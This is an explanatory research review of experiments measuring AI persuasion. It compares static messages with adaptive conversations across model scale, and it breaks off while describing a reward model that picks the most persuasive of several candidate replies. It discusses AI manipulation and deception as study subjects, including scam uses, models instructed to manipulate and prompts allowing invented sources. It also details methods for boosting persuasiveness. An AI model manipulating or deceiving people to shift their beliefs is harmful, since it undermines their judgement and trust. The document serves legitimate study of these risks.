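# Measuring how adaptive real-time manipulation scales with model capability

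## What is being measured, and against what baseline

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can write arguments and appeals that change what people believe or do, and a growing number of experiments measure by how much. Some test a static message, a text fixed in advance that the person reads but can't reply to. Others test an interactive persuader, an AI that exchanges several messages with the person and can respond to what they say. Two recurring questions are whether the interactive persuader has more effect than the static message, and whether its advantage grows as models become more capable. If it does, later models will be more persuasive in conversation than tests on today's models show, and by a wider margin than the results for static messages would suggest.

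Online investment fraud shows the difference between the two formats. Reuters, in *A scammer’s guide*, described two handbooks that tell fraudsters how to work on a target over a week. Such a handbook is the same for every target, so the fraudster has to improvise when a target raises a doubt that its writer did not foresee. Insurance Journal's *ChatGPT Was Used ‘to Help Scammers Do Their Thing’* (2025) describes a worker in an Asian scam compound whose bosses gave him day-by-day scripts. When the American estate agents he was deceiving asked about cryptocurrency or local housing markets, he copied their questions into ChatGPT and got credible answers. There the chatbot only filled the gaps in a human's script, but an AI can also run the whole exchange, as one did for seven days in an experiment in *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025).

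### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) treats persuasion as any influence that shapes a belief or action and that the person could, at least in theory, resist. The possibility of resisting separates persuasion from coercion. Persuasion in this sense includes both rational persuasion and manipulation. Rational persuasion relies on relevant facts, sound reasons and trustworthy evidence. Manipulation exploits biases and mental shortcuts, or misrepresents information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making.

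*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) restates the distinction in terms of the capacity to reason. Rational persuasion succeeds only if the evidence holds up when the person examines it, while manipulation avoids or weakens that scrutiny. Deception is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. A fraudster who invents a fund's past returns is deceiving the target. One who sends friendly messages for a week and then makes the target feel guilty for hesitating is manipulating them, perhaps without saying anything false.

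Other writers define persuasion differently. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, uses "persuasion" only for giving people reasons they can inspect and reject. Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, explicitly includes deception, relationship-building and hijacking attention. A claim about "AI persuasion" can therefore refer to honest argument or deception, depending on who makes it.

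Most experiments measure persuasion in the widest sense, mainly because they ask participants to rate their agreement with a claim from 0 to 100 before and after they interact with the AI. A shift from 40 to 52 looks the same whether sound evidence, an invented statistic or an appeal to guilt caused it. Akbulut and colleagues had this problem even though they told a model to manipulate people, because the participants who changed their minds may have responded to the ordinary arguments that accompanied the manipulative ones. They therefore call their outcome measure "persuasive efficacy". To measure manipulation itself, they separately counted the model's replies that contained cues such as false urgency or appeals to fear, and they call the frequency of these cues the model's propensity.

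Even with both measures, it is difficult to attribute a change of mind to a particular cue. El-Sayed and colleagues concede that rational persuasion and manipulation are hard to separate in practice, and give the example of a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise but also shames the client's body. Researchers also cannot justify causing participants real harm, which further limits the evidence. So when persuasive effects rise with capability, the cause could be better manipulation or better honest argument.

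### What "adaptive" can mean

Adaptation means changing the content or tactics of a message based on what the target has said or what the AI knows about them. The target is the person the AI tries to influence or, in some tests, a model standing in for a person. At least four different abilities fit this definition, and an experiment can include one without the others.

The plainest is replying to objections, as ChatGPT did for the scam worker. Almost any conversation with a competent chatbot involves this.

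Using personal data is separate from adapting during a conversation, and a model can do it without conversing. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had models write texts personalised from each participant's profile, which the participants could only read. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, let models converse with people and randomised whether the model also received personal data, such as the participant's initial attitude and their written reasons for it. Models without the data could still respond to what people said. El-Sayed and colleagues divide personalisation more finely, including into adjusting to a person's views, mood or stable psychological traits. A model that picks out anxious people and sends them frightening messages would be adjusting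 to a stable trait.

A persuader may also change tactics partway through a conversation, for instance by switching from statistics to a personal story once the target dismisses the statistics. El-Sayed and colleagues cite this real-time adjustment as one reason generative AI poses a new kind of risk. It goes beyond answering objections, which a persuader can do without changing tactics. Measuring belief only before and after a conversation doesn't show which tactic changed it. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports a study that tried to address this by asking people for their belief at each turn. Over 255 completed four-turn dialogues, mostly with OpenAI's GPT-5, beliefs followed varied paths within a conversation, and some rhetorical strategies worked better than others.

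Finally, an AI may learn across sessions. It might remember one target from day to day, or learn from many targets which approaches work. Gausen, in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*, a talk on research at the UK government's AI Security Institute, points out that influence accumulates over repeated exposure. A single-session experiment can't measure that accumulation.

Comparing a conversation with a static message tests several of these abilities together and doesn't control for length. In the 2025 experiments of Hackenburg and colleagues, the static message was 200 words long, while the average conversation took seven turns and nine minutes. Some of the gain from conversation could come from more time and more arguments, without any adaptation. To isolate adaptation, an experimenter would need another group who chat for equally long with a persuader whose replies ignore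 what they say.

### Effects, controls and uncertainty

Gausen argues that testing a model's outputs can detect persuasive arguments but cannot establish their effect, which depends on who reads them, for how long and in what setting. Researchers therefore rely on randomised experiments with people. Chance decides who talks to the AI, so the groups start out alike on average. If participants chose for themselves, the group that talked to the AI would contain more people who like arguing with chatbots.

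The persuasive effect is the difference in average outcome between people exposed to persuasion and a control group, usually in percentage points (pp). If the control group's agreement averages 50 on the 0 to 100 scale and the exposed group's averages 58, the effect is 8 pp. Because this is an average, it could mean that everyone moved by 8 points or that only one person in five moved, by 40 points each.

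Control groups differ from study to study, so an effect of zero means different things. In the static-message experiment of Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of a log scaling law for political persuasion*, the control group saw no message. Dalmiere and colleagues gave theirs a neutral text. Akbulut and colleagues gave theirs information cards that already leaned towards one side, so an effect of zero in that study means the AI did as well as a slanted text. Their comparison comes close to the conversation advantage, which is the effect of a conversation minus the effect of a static message by the same model on the same issues. Subtracting one study's static figure from another study's conversation figure would be an unsafe way to calculate that advantage. Dalmiere and colleagues, drawing on earlier theoretical work, warn that persuasiveness scores from systems with different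 degrees of interactivity are not comparable.

When the outcome is a yes or no, such as signing a petition, researchers often report an odds ratio, which is the odds of the outcome in one group divided by the odds in another. A ratio of 1 means no difference. If 30% of one group sign and 20% of the other, the odds are 30/70 and 20/80, and the ratio is about 1.7. The same ratio would raise a starting rate of 2% to only about 3.4%, so an odds ratio is a poor guide to how many people changed their behaviour unless the starting rate is known.

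Every such figure has sampling error. A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that would capture the true value in 95% of repeated experiments. If the interval for a difference includes 0, or the interval for an odds ratio includes 1, the data are compatible with no effect, though they may also be compatible with a sizeable one.

### Three measures of capability

The experiments on scale mostly rank models by size. In 2024 Hackenburg and colleagues used the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside a model. In 2025 they used effective compute, an estimate of the arithmetic operations used in pre-training, the first stage, in which a model learns from a large body of text. For the open models, this is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training text. For Llama 3 405B, 6 × 405 billion × 15 trillion comes to about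 3.6 × 10²⁵ operations. Developers do not publish these numbers for closed models such as GPT-4.5, so the researchers used outside estimates.

One can also measure capability by generation, comparing a newer model with the one it replaced, which is what most people mean when they say AI is improving. Another option is benchmark ability, meaning performance on standard tests. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) combined 1,324 scores by 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single scale. They assume that a model's score on a benchmark rises along an S-shaped curve with the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and they estimate capability and difficulty together.

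These measures can rank the same models differently. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4o scores 1.77, GPT-4.5 scores 2.09 and GPT-5, at its high setting, scores 2.65, which is also the order in which OpenAI released them. But GPT-5 probably took less training compute than GPT-4.5, which it beats on many tasks, according to *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) by the research organisation Epoch AI. OpenAI had concentrated on post-training, the later stage that shapes how a model behaves, and Epoch AI estimates that new methods there could replace roughly nine-tenths of the pre-training at equal performance.

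Compute misses differences in persuasion as well. Two versions of GPT-4o with the same estimated compute differed by 3.5 pp in the 2025 experiments.

Benchmark ability captures the results of post-training, but it may not capture the ones that matter for manipulation. Ho and colleagues say that no single number fully describes what a model can do, and they find that Claude models do better on a coding benchmark than their overall score predicts. *Frontier Lag* (2026) quotes Epoch's caution that specialised models can score low on its index while being very capable in their field. Such an index could also miss conversational ability. *TurnWise* (2026) compares models' performance in single exchanges and in longer ones, and concludes that skill over several turns is a distinct dimension that the usual single-turn tests miss.

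### Two slopes

The simplest experiment that could answer the question has four groups, plus a control. A weaker model writes static messages for one group and converses with another, and a stronger model does the same with two more. All groups have comparable participants and the same issues and instructions, and the two models ideally have the same post-training. Each model's conversation advantage is the effect of its conversations minus the effect of its static messages. The experiment measures the difference between the two models' advantages.

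With more than two models, one can fit a line for each format:

effect = a + b × log₁₀(compute)

Here b is the number of percentage points that each tenfold increase in compute (an order of magnitude) adds to the effect, and a sets the height of the line. Subtracting the static line from the conversation line gives the advantage:

advantage = (a_conversation − a_static) + (b_conversation − b_static) × log₁₀(compute)

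If the two slopes are equal, the last term is zero and the advantage is the same at every scale. The advantage grows with scale only if the slope b is larger for conversation than for static messages.

The numbers in this table are invented. Static messages start at 4 percentage points (pp) and gain 1 pp per tenfold increase. Conversation starts at 7 pp and gains either 1 pp (equal slopes) or 2 pp (steeper slope) per tenfold increase.

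| Compute | Static | Conversation, equal slope | Advantage | Conversation, steeper slope | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²³ | 4 | 7 | 3 | 7 | 3 |
| 10²⁴ | 5 | 8 | 3 | 9 | 4 |
| 10²⁵ | 6 | 9 | 3 | 11 | 5 |
| 10²⁶ | 7 | 10 | 3 | 13 | 6 |

With equal slopes, conversation beats the static message by 3 pp at every scale, and its own effect rises from 7 pp to 10 pp. Someone who tested only conversations would see that rise and might attribute it to better adaptation, even though static messages improved just as fast. Percentages mislead in the other direction, because the gap stays at 3 pp while conversation goes from 75% more effective than the static message in the top row to 43% more effective in the bottom row.

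A difference between two advantages is also hard to measure precisely because it carries the sampling error of four groups. Suppose, again with invented figures, that individual answers have a standard deviation (their typical spread around the average) of 20 points. With 1,000 people in each group, the 95% interval around the change in advantage extends about 2.5 pp either way, which is too wide to reliably detect a real increase of 1 pp. Narrowing the interval to 1 pp either way takes about 6,100 people per group, or nearly 25,000 in all. A study can therefore be large enough to show that conversation beats a static message but far too small to detect whether the gap is widening.

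The slope may be steeper for conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues raised this possibility in 2025, and *Ψ-Bench* (2026) shows one way it could happen. Over six-turn debates, stronger models kept improving their results, while weaker ones levelled off early and the small ones among them tended to repeat themselves. However, the targets were simulated and another model judged the outcome.

The two slopes measured on people can't be compared directly. The slope for static messages is 1.26 pp per unit of the natural logarithm of parameters, and the slope for conversations is 1.59 pp per tenfold increase in compute. A unit of the natural logarithm is a 2.7-fold increase, so a tenfold increase is 2.3 units. Even with both slopes converted to tenfold increases, one is for parameters and the other is for compute. A model with ten times the parameters takes ten times the compute to train only if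 it trains on the same amount of text, and developers usually train larger models on more.

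## Single messages from 24 models

The main evidence on how static messages improve with scale comes from one large experiment, first described in the 2024 preprint on a "log scaling law". *Scaling language model size yields diminishing returns for single-message political persuasion* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the peer-reviewed account. In April and May 2024, the researchers recruited 25,982 American adults online and randomly gave each person one of ten policy proposals, such as abolishing the electoral college or tightening border restrictions. Three-quarters of the participants read a message by one of 24 language models, one in twenty read a message by a human writer, and one in five read nothing. Everyone then answered four questions about the proposal on a 0 to 100 scale. Each model had written three messages of about 200 words on each proposal, 720 in all.

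Twenty-two of the models were open models from the Pythia, Qwen1.5, Llama 2, Yi and Falcon families, with between 70 million and 72 billion parameters. The researchers post-trained all of these on the same 10,000 examples of instructions with good answers. In a pilot, Llama 2 7B did about as well after this short training as the version post-trained by its developer, Meta. The other two models, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus, were among the best available at the time. Their developers have not published their sizes, so the researchers assumed 300 billion parameters for each. The developers also did their own post-training on these two, so size and post-training vary together at the top of the range.

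The human comparison used ten messages, one per issue, that had worked well in an earlier persuasion experiment. No model was significantly more persuasive than these messages, and several models with 7 to 13 billion parameters were about as persuasive. Ten messages written by researchers are a modest benchmark, so this result provides little evidence about how the models would compare with a professional campaign writer.

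### The fitted curve

A message from a model of average size moved agreement by 5.77 pp (95% interval 4.07 to 7.48) relative to reading nothing. Larger models did better, along this curve:

effect = a + 1.26 × ln(parameters)

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and the slope's interval runs from 0.65 to 1.87. Each tenfold increase in parameters therefore adds about 2.9 pp, whatever the starting size. The table applies the slope to three increases within the tested range.

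| Increase in parameters | Parameters added | Gain in effect | Gain per billion added |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 to 7 billion | 6.3 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.46 pp |
| 7 to 70 billion | 63 billion | 2.9 pp | 0.05 pp |
| 70 to 300 billion | 230 billion | 1.8 pp | 0.01 pp |

The last column shows the diminishing returns that Hackenburg and colleagues describe, with each additional billion parameters adding less persuasiveness than the one before. But developers tend to multiply model size rather than add a fixed number of parameters, and each tenfold increase adds the same 2.9 pp. Persuasiveness can therefore grow steadily on a logarithmic curve as long as models keep growing by multiples.

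The slope also varies widely between issues, with a standard deviation of 0.87 across the ten, more than half its average value. In the preprint, Hackenburg and colleagues show that messages on affirmative action had small effects that grew little with model size, while those on privatising veterans' healthcare had much larger effects that grew faster.

The researchers conclude that the frontier models were only slightly more persuasive than models a tenth of their size or smaller. Their own curve fits this conclusion poorly, because it rises by 4.7 pp between 7 and 300 billion parameters, which is most of the average effect. Yet the direct comparison found no significant difference between Qwen1.5-7B and either frontier model. Imprecision may explain this discrepancy, since only about 350 people read messages by each of the 14 smallest models, against about 2,400 for each frontier model.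 If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the confidence interval for the difference between a small model and a frontier model would extend more than 2 pp either way, even before allowing for chance variation in the messages each model wrote.

The true curve may instead flatten near the top. Of the shapes the researchers tried, the best fit was a log-logistic curve, which rises slowly, then steeply, and then levels off. Its advantage was moderate, with an average error of 1.40 points when predicting each model's result from the other 23, compared with 1.47 for the logarithmic curve and 1.51 for a power law, which levels off less.

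Curves that fit the data about equally well give very different predictions for larger models. According to the log-logistic curve, a model with 3 trillion parameters would be less than 1 pp more persuasive than one with 300 billion, and a model with 30 trillion would be 1.25 pp more persuasive. With the logarithmic slope, the increase from 300 billion to 3 trillion would alone add 2.9 pp, and the researchers say that a power law could add as much as 5 pp by 30 trillion. They did not plan this comparison of curves in advance and call it exploratory. If GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus are larger than assumed, with 1.7 trillion parameters each as unconfirmed reports suggest, the evidence for flattening is stronger because the log-logistic curve fits better than the alternatives by a clearer margin.

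### Is coherence the whole explanation?

Knowing why larger models wrote more persuasive messages would make a forecast more reliable. Hackenburg and colleagues gave each message a "task completion" score from 0 to 3, with one point each for legible English, staying on the topic and arguing the assigned side. Two authors scored 200 messages by hand. GPT-4, whose judgements matched theirs 96% of the time, then scored the full set. The researchers also measured length, readability, variety of vocabulary, and the share of moral and emotional words.

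Only task completion predicted how persuasive a model was. Models with an average task completion score of 2 or less had no estimated effect, and between 2.5 and 3 the effect rose steeply with the score. Larger models scored higher, and both frontier models got full marks. When the researchers adjusted for the score, in effect comparing models of different sizes that completed the task equally well, the link between size and persuasion shrank towards zero and was no longer statistically significant.

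On this account, the smallest models fail because they write garbled or irrelevant text, and a model that can write a clear argument for the right side gains little from being larger. Bocconi University, where co-author Paul Röttger works, says in its summary that the frontier models' edge was not due to "rhetorical magic". The researchers wrote in the preprint's abstract that task completion "appears to account for" the larger models' advantage, but in the later journal abstract they said only that better coherence and consistency may do so. They did not assign task completion scores at random, so the advantage could come from some other, unmeasured quality that also improves with size.

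Adjusting for the scores also removes part of the effect of capability, because writing clearly and following instructions are part of being a capable model. The total gain from size is still the 1.26 pp of the original curve, and the adjusted figure covers only the part of that gain that doesn't come through the scores. That part is hard to estimate from 24 models whose scores and sizes rise together, so the lack of a significant result does not show that it is zero.

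Another weakness is that the score stops at 3. A dull but relevant argument gets the same marks as the best possible one, so the measure can't detect improvement among models that already write well. The researchers also didn't count the facts in each message. In their later experiments on conversation, Hackenburg and colleagues found that models persuaded people more when they made more fact-checkable claims, which a coherence score would miss.

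Those later experiments, which included static messages by two newer models, do give the coherence account some support. The reported differences between conversation and static text imply that GPT-4o's messages had an effect of about 7.2 pp and GPT-4.5's about 6.9 pp, although GPT-4.5 took an estimated five to six times as much compute. This would be expected if static persuasion had levelled off, but the two results come from separate studies with different sets of issues, so they are weak evidence about the slope.

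The results of Dalmiere and colleagues, however, suggest that coherence is more a minimum requirement for persuasion than a full explanation of it. They kept model size fixed at 8 billion parameters and changed only the training. In their experiment with 835 people, a model trained on persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.30 standard deviations more than the same model before that step. Basic legibility is unlikely to explain the difference, because they had used another AI to sort trial outputs into coherent text and gibberish when choosing their training settings. But the weaker model had just been trained on conspiracy websites, which may have made it an unusually poor persuader. GPT-4, whose Turbo version scored full marks for coherence, did no better in their study than a neutral text, which it should have beaten if coherence were enough.

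### Anthropic's comparison of Claude generations

Dalmiere and colleagues took their persuasive arguments from *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an April 2024 study in which Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compared models by generation. Anthropic's researchers chose 28 topics on which they expected few people to have settled views, such as the ethics of space exploration, and wrote two opposing claims about each. Participants rated their support for a claim from 1 to 7, read an argument of about 250 words in its favour, and rated the claim again. Each argument was judged by three of the 3,832 participants.

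Among the small, cheap models, Claude 3 Haiku was more persuasive than Claude Instant 1.2. Among the large ones, Claude 3 Opus was the most persuasive, followed by Claude 2 and then Claude 1.3. Human writers, who were competing for a bonus, had the highest average score, but the difference from Claude 3 Opus was not statistically significant. Most participants either kept their rating or raised it by one point.

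The trend is across product generations, although Anthropic described it as a scaling trend. The company did not publish the models' sizes, and successive generations can differ in training data and post-training as well as in scale. The trend also rests on five models, only three of which belong to the large class. As a control for people changing their answers for unrelated reasons, the researchers had participants read arguments against indisputable facts, such as the freezing point of water, and found almost no change in their ratings. But people hold such facts far more firmly than opinions about space ethics, so the control can't rule out that some participants raised their second rating because they thought the experimenters expected it. That would inflate every model's score, though it would not by itself put the newer models ahead.

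If the ranking is right, the coherence account doesn't easily explain it. Claude 2 could already write a clear 250-word argument on an assigned topic, so its successor's lead presumably came from something other than coherence. The most persuasive of the four prompts allowed the model to invent facts and sources, and asking for logical reasoning and evidence worked better than asking for rhetoric and emotional appeals. The apparent strength of the evidence may therefore matter more than style in an argument of fixed length.

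### What the static curve leaves open

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) point out in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that the newest models on the curve are Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo. Their experiments covered seven models from 2025, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but used conversations, so they don't extend the curve for static messages. That curve's horizontal axis is the number of parameters, so it also can't predict the effect of newer post-training methods. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 12 pp for static messages, but they didn't train their models to persuade, and they say the ceiling could be higher for models trained to do so.

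The short format may also hide differences between models. A 200-word message has room for perhaps three or four points, so a stronger model that could produce twenty good ones can't use the rest. The models also had no information about the reader, so they could not choose the points that would matter most to that person. The researchers suggest that larger models may have persuasive abilities that a 200-word text did not bring out.

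The most important limitation is that nobody could reply to the messages. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025) suggests how replies might change the results, though its targets were AI models. With one round of persuasion, the average gains of the models it tested ranged from near zero to 0.23 on its scale. With three rounds, the gap between models widened, and the strongest, DeepSeek-R1, reached 1.27. The wider gap may not come from adaptation, because three rounds also leave room for more arguments. Simulated targets may also be a poor guide to how people respond. When Anthropic had models rate the persuasiveness of arguments, their scores did not correlate well with human judgements.

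The log-logistic curve implies that the effect of static messages has nearly levelled off with scale. If so, even a modest rise in the effect of conversation with scale would widen the conversation advantage. A modest rise might not be enough if the effect of static messages continues to follow the logarithmic curve.

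## Conversations compared with fixed messages across 19 models

The main evidence on conversation comes from three experiments that Hackenburg and colleagues ran in the United Kingdom between December 2024 and May 2025. They released a preprint in July 2025, and *Science* published the final version on 4 December (press release by Hackenburg and Margetts, 2025, *Oxford and AISI researchers reveal how conversational AI can change political opinions*). The main estimates are the same in both versions. A few secondary figures differ slightly, and the manuscript of the *Science* article also includes the effects of the static messages, which the preprint omitted.

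*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) lists 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues in its published abstract. The participant total counts some people more than once, because 42,357 individuals took part and many joined more than one experiment.

Each participant received one proposal at random, such as cutting immigration or letting the police use live facial recognition. They rated it on three 0 to 100 scales and explained their view in writing. Most then chatted with a model instructed to persuade them. They had to take at least two turns and could take up to ten, and they received the same fee regardless. The average was seven turns. Most of the control group chatted with an AI about something non-political, such as cats or working from home. Everyone then rated the proposal again.

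The first experiment compared 13 models on ten issues. The second tested training methods meant to make models more persuasive, and the third compared the strongest commercial models of the time. The second and third experiments used a wider set of 697 issues.

### The advantage over a 200-word message

In the first and third experiments, some participants read a 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o wrote the messages in the first experiment and GPT-4.5 in the third. Conversation moved people 2.94 percentage points further than the message did for GPT-4o and 3.60 points further for GPT-4.5, which the researchers describe as gains of 41% and 52%. They note that smaller studies had found no such advantage.

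If the 3.60 pp difference between the conversation and the message is 52% of the message's effect, the message moved people by 3.60 / 0.52 = 6.9 pp and the conversation by 6.9 + 3.6 = 10.5 pp. This matches the 10.5 pp measured for GPT-4.5's conversations.

The figures for GPT-4o are inconsistent. If the conversation's effect were 41% larger than the message's, the 2.94 pp difference between them would imply effects of 2.94 / 0.41 = 7.2 pp for the message and 10.1 pp for the conversation. But the conversations had a measured effect of only 8.4 pp in that experiment, so the 41% looks like an error. Subtracting 2.94 from 8.4 leaves about 5.5 pp for the message. The *Science* manuscript gives 6.1 pp, which comes from the participants who also answered a follow-up survey a month later.

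| | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of conversation | 8.4 pp | 10.5 pp |
| Conversation advantage (95% interval) | 2.94 pp (1.45 to 4.43) | 3.60 pp (2.55 to 4.65) |
| Effect of message, by subtraction | 5.5 pp | 6.9 pp |
| Advantage relative to message | 54% | 52% |

With the lower figure for GPT-4o, GPT-4.5's messages were about 1 percentage point more persuasive than GPT-4o's, whereas the published percentages put them slightly behind. The two models' results therefore no longer support the idea that static persuasion has levelled off.

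Differences in instructions explain little of the 3 pp advantage of conversations over static messages. In conversation, the models followed one of eight randomly chosen prompts, seven of which set out a strategy such as storytelling or presenting evidence. The models that wrote static messages received no strategy. But the eight prompts averaged only 0.3 pp better than a plain instruction to be persuasive in the first experiment, and were slightly worse in the third.

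The greater volume of text is harder to rule out as an explanation, since GPT-4o sent an average of nine messages per conversation in the first experiment. A separate experiment limited an AI to human speed and length, so it gives more direct evidence of how much volume matters.

The advantage may also be short-lived. When the researchers asked participants about the same issue a month later, 36% of the effect of GPT-4o's conversations remained. For a second conversation, on the wider set of issues, it was 42%. The article's main text presents this as evidence of lasting persuasion, but it doesn't say how the static message did. According to the supplement, half of the message's effect survived, so the two formats ended up almost level:

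| | Immediately | After a month (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o conversation | 8.80 pp | 3.17 pp (2.14 to 4.19) |
| GPT-4o message | 6.05 pp | 3.00 pp (1.51 to 4.50) |

The best estimate is that nearly all of GPT-4o's conversation advantage had disappeared within a month, though the intervals are wide enough that a lead of 1 percentage point or more could have remained. The researchers did not run a follow-up for GPT-4.5.

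### How conversation improves with scale

Hackenburg and colleagues estimated the slope from 17 models without special training in persuasion, whose effective compute ranged from about 7 × 10²¹ to 4.6 × 10²⁶ operations. Each tenfold increase in compute added 1.59 percentage points to the effect of a conversation (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13).

The researchers post-trained ten of the models in this estimate themselves, all open models, using the same 100,000 ordinary conversations for each. Developers including OpenAI and xAI post-trained the other seven with their own undisclosed methods. A line through those seven would overstate the effect of scale if developers put more work into post-training their largest models, and understate it if they happened to make a large model terse or cautious. Giving every model the same post-training removes this problem.

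Among the ten uniformly trained models, the slope was 1.83 pp per tenfold increase (1.42 to 2.25).

| Model | Effective compute | Effect of conversation (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5 0.5B | 7.2 × 10²¹ | 1.2 pp (0.0 to 2.5) |
| Qwen1.5 1.8B | 2.6 × 10²² | 1.7 pp (0.5 to 2.8) |
| Qwen1.5 4B | 5.8 × 10²² | 3.1 pp (1.9 to 4.3) |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 1.7 × 10²³ | 5.4 pp (4.5 to 6.4) |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 3.4 × 10²³ | 4.9 pp (3.9 to 5.9) |
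| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.2 × 10²³ | 5.2 pp (4.2 to 6.3) |
| Qwen1.5 32B | 7.7 × 10²³ | 7.4 pp (6.3 to 8.4) |
| Qwen1.5 72B | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 6.3 pp (5.1 to 7.4) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 8.0 pp (6.8 to 9.1) |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 8.7 pp (8.1 to 9.3) |

The gains seem to shrink as models get larger. Between the Qwen models with 0.5 and 7 billion parameters, the effect grew by about 3 pp per tenfold increase in compute. Between the two largest Llama models it grew by about 1 pp. The researchers also fitted a flexible curve, which predicted left-out models somewhat better than the straight line did. The improvement fell just short of statistical significance, so they kept the line. Their forecasts depend on that choice. They predict a gain of 1.59 pp for a model with ten times the compute of current frontier models, and 3.19 pp for one with a hundred times.

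Among the seven models that developers had post-trained, the slope was 0.32 pp, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85. This interval is compatible with both no effect of scale and the slope for the uniformly trained models. Individual models' effects did not rise consistently with compute. In the second experiment, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o had nearly the same effect, about 8.5 pp, although GPT-4o took an estimated 15 times as much compute. Grok-3, which probably took the most compute, had an effect of 9.1 pp, less than GPT-4.5.

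### Does the advantage grow?

The seven Qwen models allow a rough comparison with the curve for single messages. Alibaba trained them all on similar amounts of text, between 2.4 and 4 trillion tokens, so their compute rises roughly in line with parameter count. A straight line through their estimates in the table rises by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase in parameters, with an interval of about 1.5 to 4.3. The single-message curve also rises by 2.9 pp per tenfold increase.

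Taken at face value, this result counts against Hackenburg and colleagues' suggestion that conversations may benefit more from scale than fixed messages do. But the two experiments differed in country, issues and post-training, and the uncertainty allows for a difference of nearly 2 percentage points in either direction.

A direct estimate would need the conversation advantage of several models, and the researchers measured it for only two. GPT-4.5's advantage was 0.66 pp larger than GPT-4o's. Since the two estimates come from separate experiments, their errors combine, and the interval for the difference runs from about −1.2 to 2.5 pp. GPT-4.5 took an estimated 5.5 times as much compute, which is 0.74 of an order of magnitude:

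slope of the advantage = 0.66 / 0.74 ≈ 0.9 pp per tenfold increase in compute

The interval for this slope is about −1.6 to 3.4, so the advantage could shrink with scale, stay constant or double with the next tenfold increase.

Even this understates the uncertainty, because it depends on compute estimates that may be wrong. The article's main table lists GPT-4o at 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, but a table in the supplement lists it at 1.5 × 10²⁶. With the second figure, GPT-4.5 took only 1.4 times as much compute as GPT-4o, and the slope becomes 4.8 pp.

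The two models also differ in post-training, so a larger advantage of conversation over static messages for GPT-4.5 need not come from scale. The first experiment compared the two formats on ten issues, while the third used 697. This change may not matter much, since the same version of GPT-4o had a similar effect in conversation in both experiments (8.4 and 8.6 pp). But GPT-4o wrote no static messages in the third experiment, so it is unknown whether conversation's advantage over them also stayed the same. A line fits any two points exactly, so these data can't be used to test whether the relationship is linear.

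### What post-training adds

Post-training can change a model's persuasiveness as much as a large increase in scale. In the third experiment, the researchers tested two versions of GPT-4o with equal estimated compute, one from August 2024 and one from March 2025. The newer one was 3.50 pp more persuasive (2.91 to 4.09), which they attribute to post-training.

Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this 3.50 pp difference exceeds the 3.19 pp gain they predict from a hundredfold increase in compute. The two figures aren't quite comparable, because the 3.50 pp includes conversations in which an extra system helped both versions choose their replies. Without that help, the difference was 3.15 pp (2.32 to 3.99), about the same as the predicted gain.

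OpenAI has not disclosed exactly what it changed between the two versions. The first experiment allows a cleaner comparison between two versions of Qwen1.5 72B built on the same pre-trained model. The version the researchers post-trained had an effect of 6.3 pp, and the version Alibaba post-trained had an effect of 8.7 pp. At the slope for uniformly trained models, gaining those 2.4 pp through compute alone would take about 20 times as much of it.

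These comparisons also limit what we can infer about frontier models from the uniform slope. Giving models the same post-training isolates the effect of scale, but that post-training was light and may not have brought out the larger models' full abilities. The comparisons don't show whether post-training widens the advantage of conversations over static messages, either. The newer GPT-4o wrote no static messages, so its 3 pp gain could reflect better arguments in any format.

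### Choosing the best of twelve replies

In the second experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues tried two ways of making models more persuasive, which OpenAI and Alibaba had presumably not been trying to do.

The researchers first trained Llama models to imitate about 9,000 of the most successful conversations from the first experiment. This added 0.26 pp, which was not statistically significant. The other method used a reward model, a second AI that scores possible replies. To build it, they took 56,283 conversations from the first experiment, cut each one off at successive points, and trained GPT-4o to predict from each partial conversation how much the person's opinion would have changed by the end. They also trained it to predict the person's next message and their ratings of the conversation, to keep it from fitting the training examples too closely.

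During a live conversation, the system repeated the following steps at every turn:

1. The participant sends a message.
2. The persuading model writes 12 candidate replies (20 in the third experiment).
3. The reward model reads the conversation so far with each candidate added, and predicts the final change in attitude.
4. The system sends the participant the candidate with the highest prediction.

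The persuading model writes twelve candidates for each reply, and a judge picks one based on what the participant has said. The persuading model does not learn from this process.

The method added an average of 2.32 pp (1.89 to 2.75) to the two Llama models tested. The 8-billion-parameter model rose from 5.9 to 9.0 pp, level with the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, which scored 8.6 pp in the same experiment. This is the 51% gain from post-training reported in the abstract. Llama 3.1 405B rose from 7.6 to 9.8 pp. The smaller model with a reward model scored higher than the larger one without it, though it took about a fiftieth of the compute.

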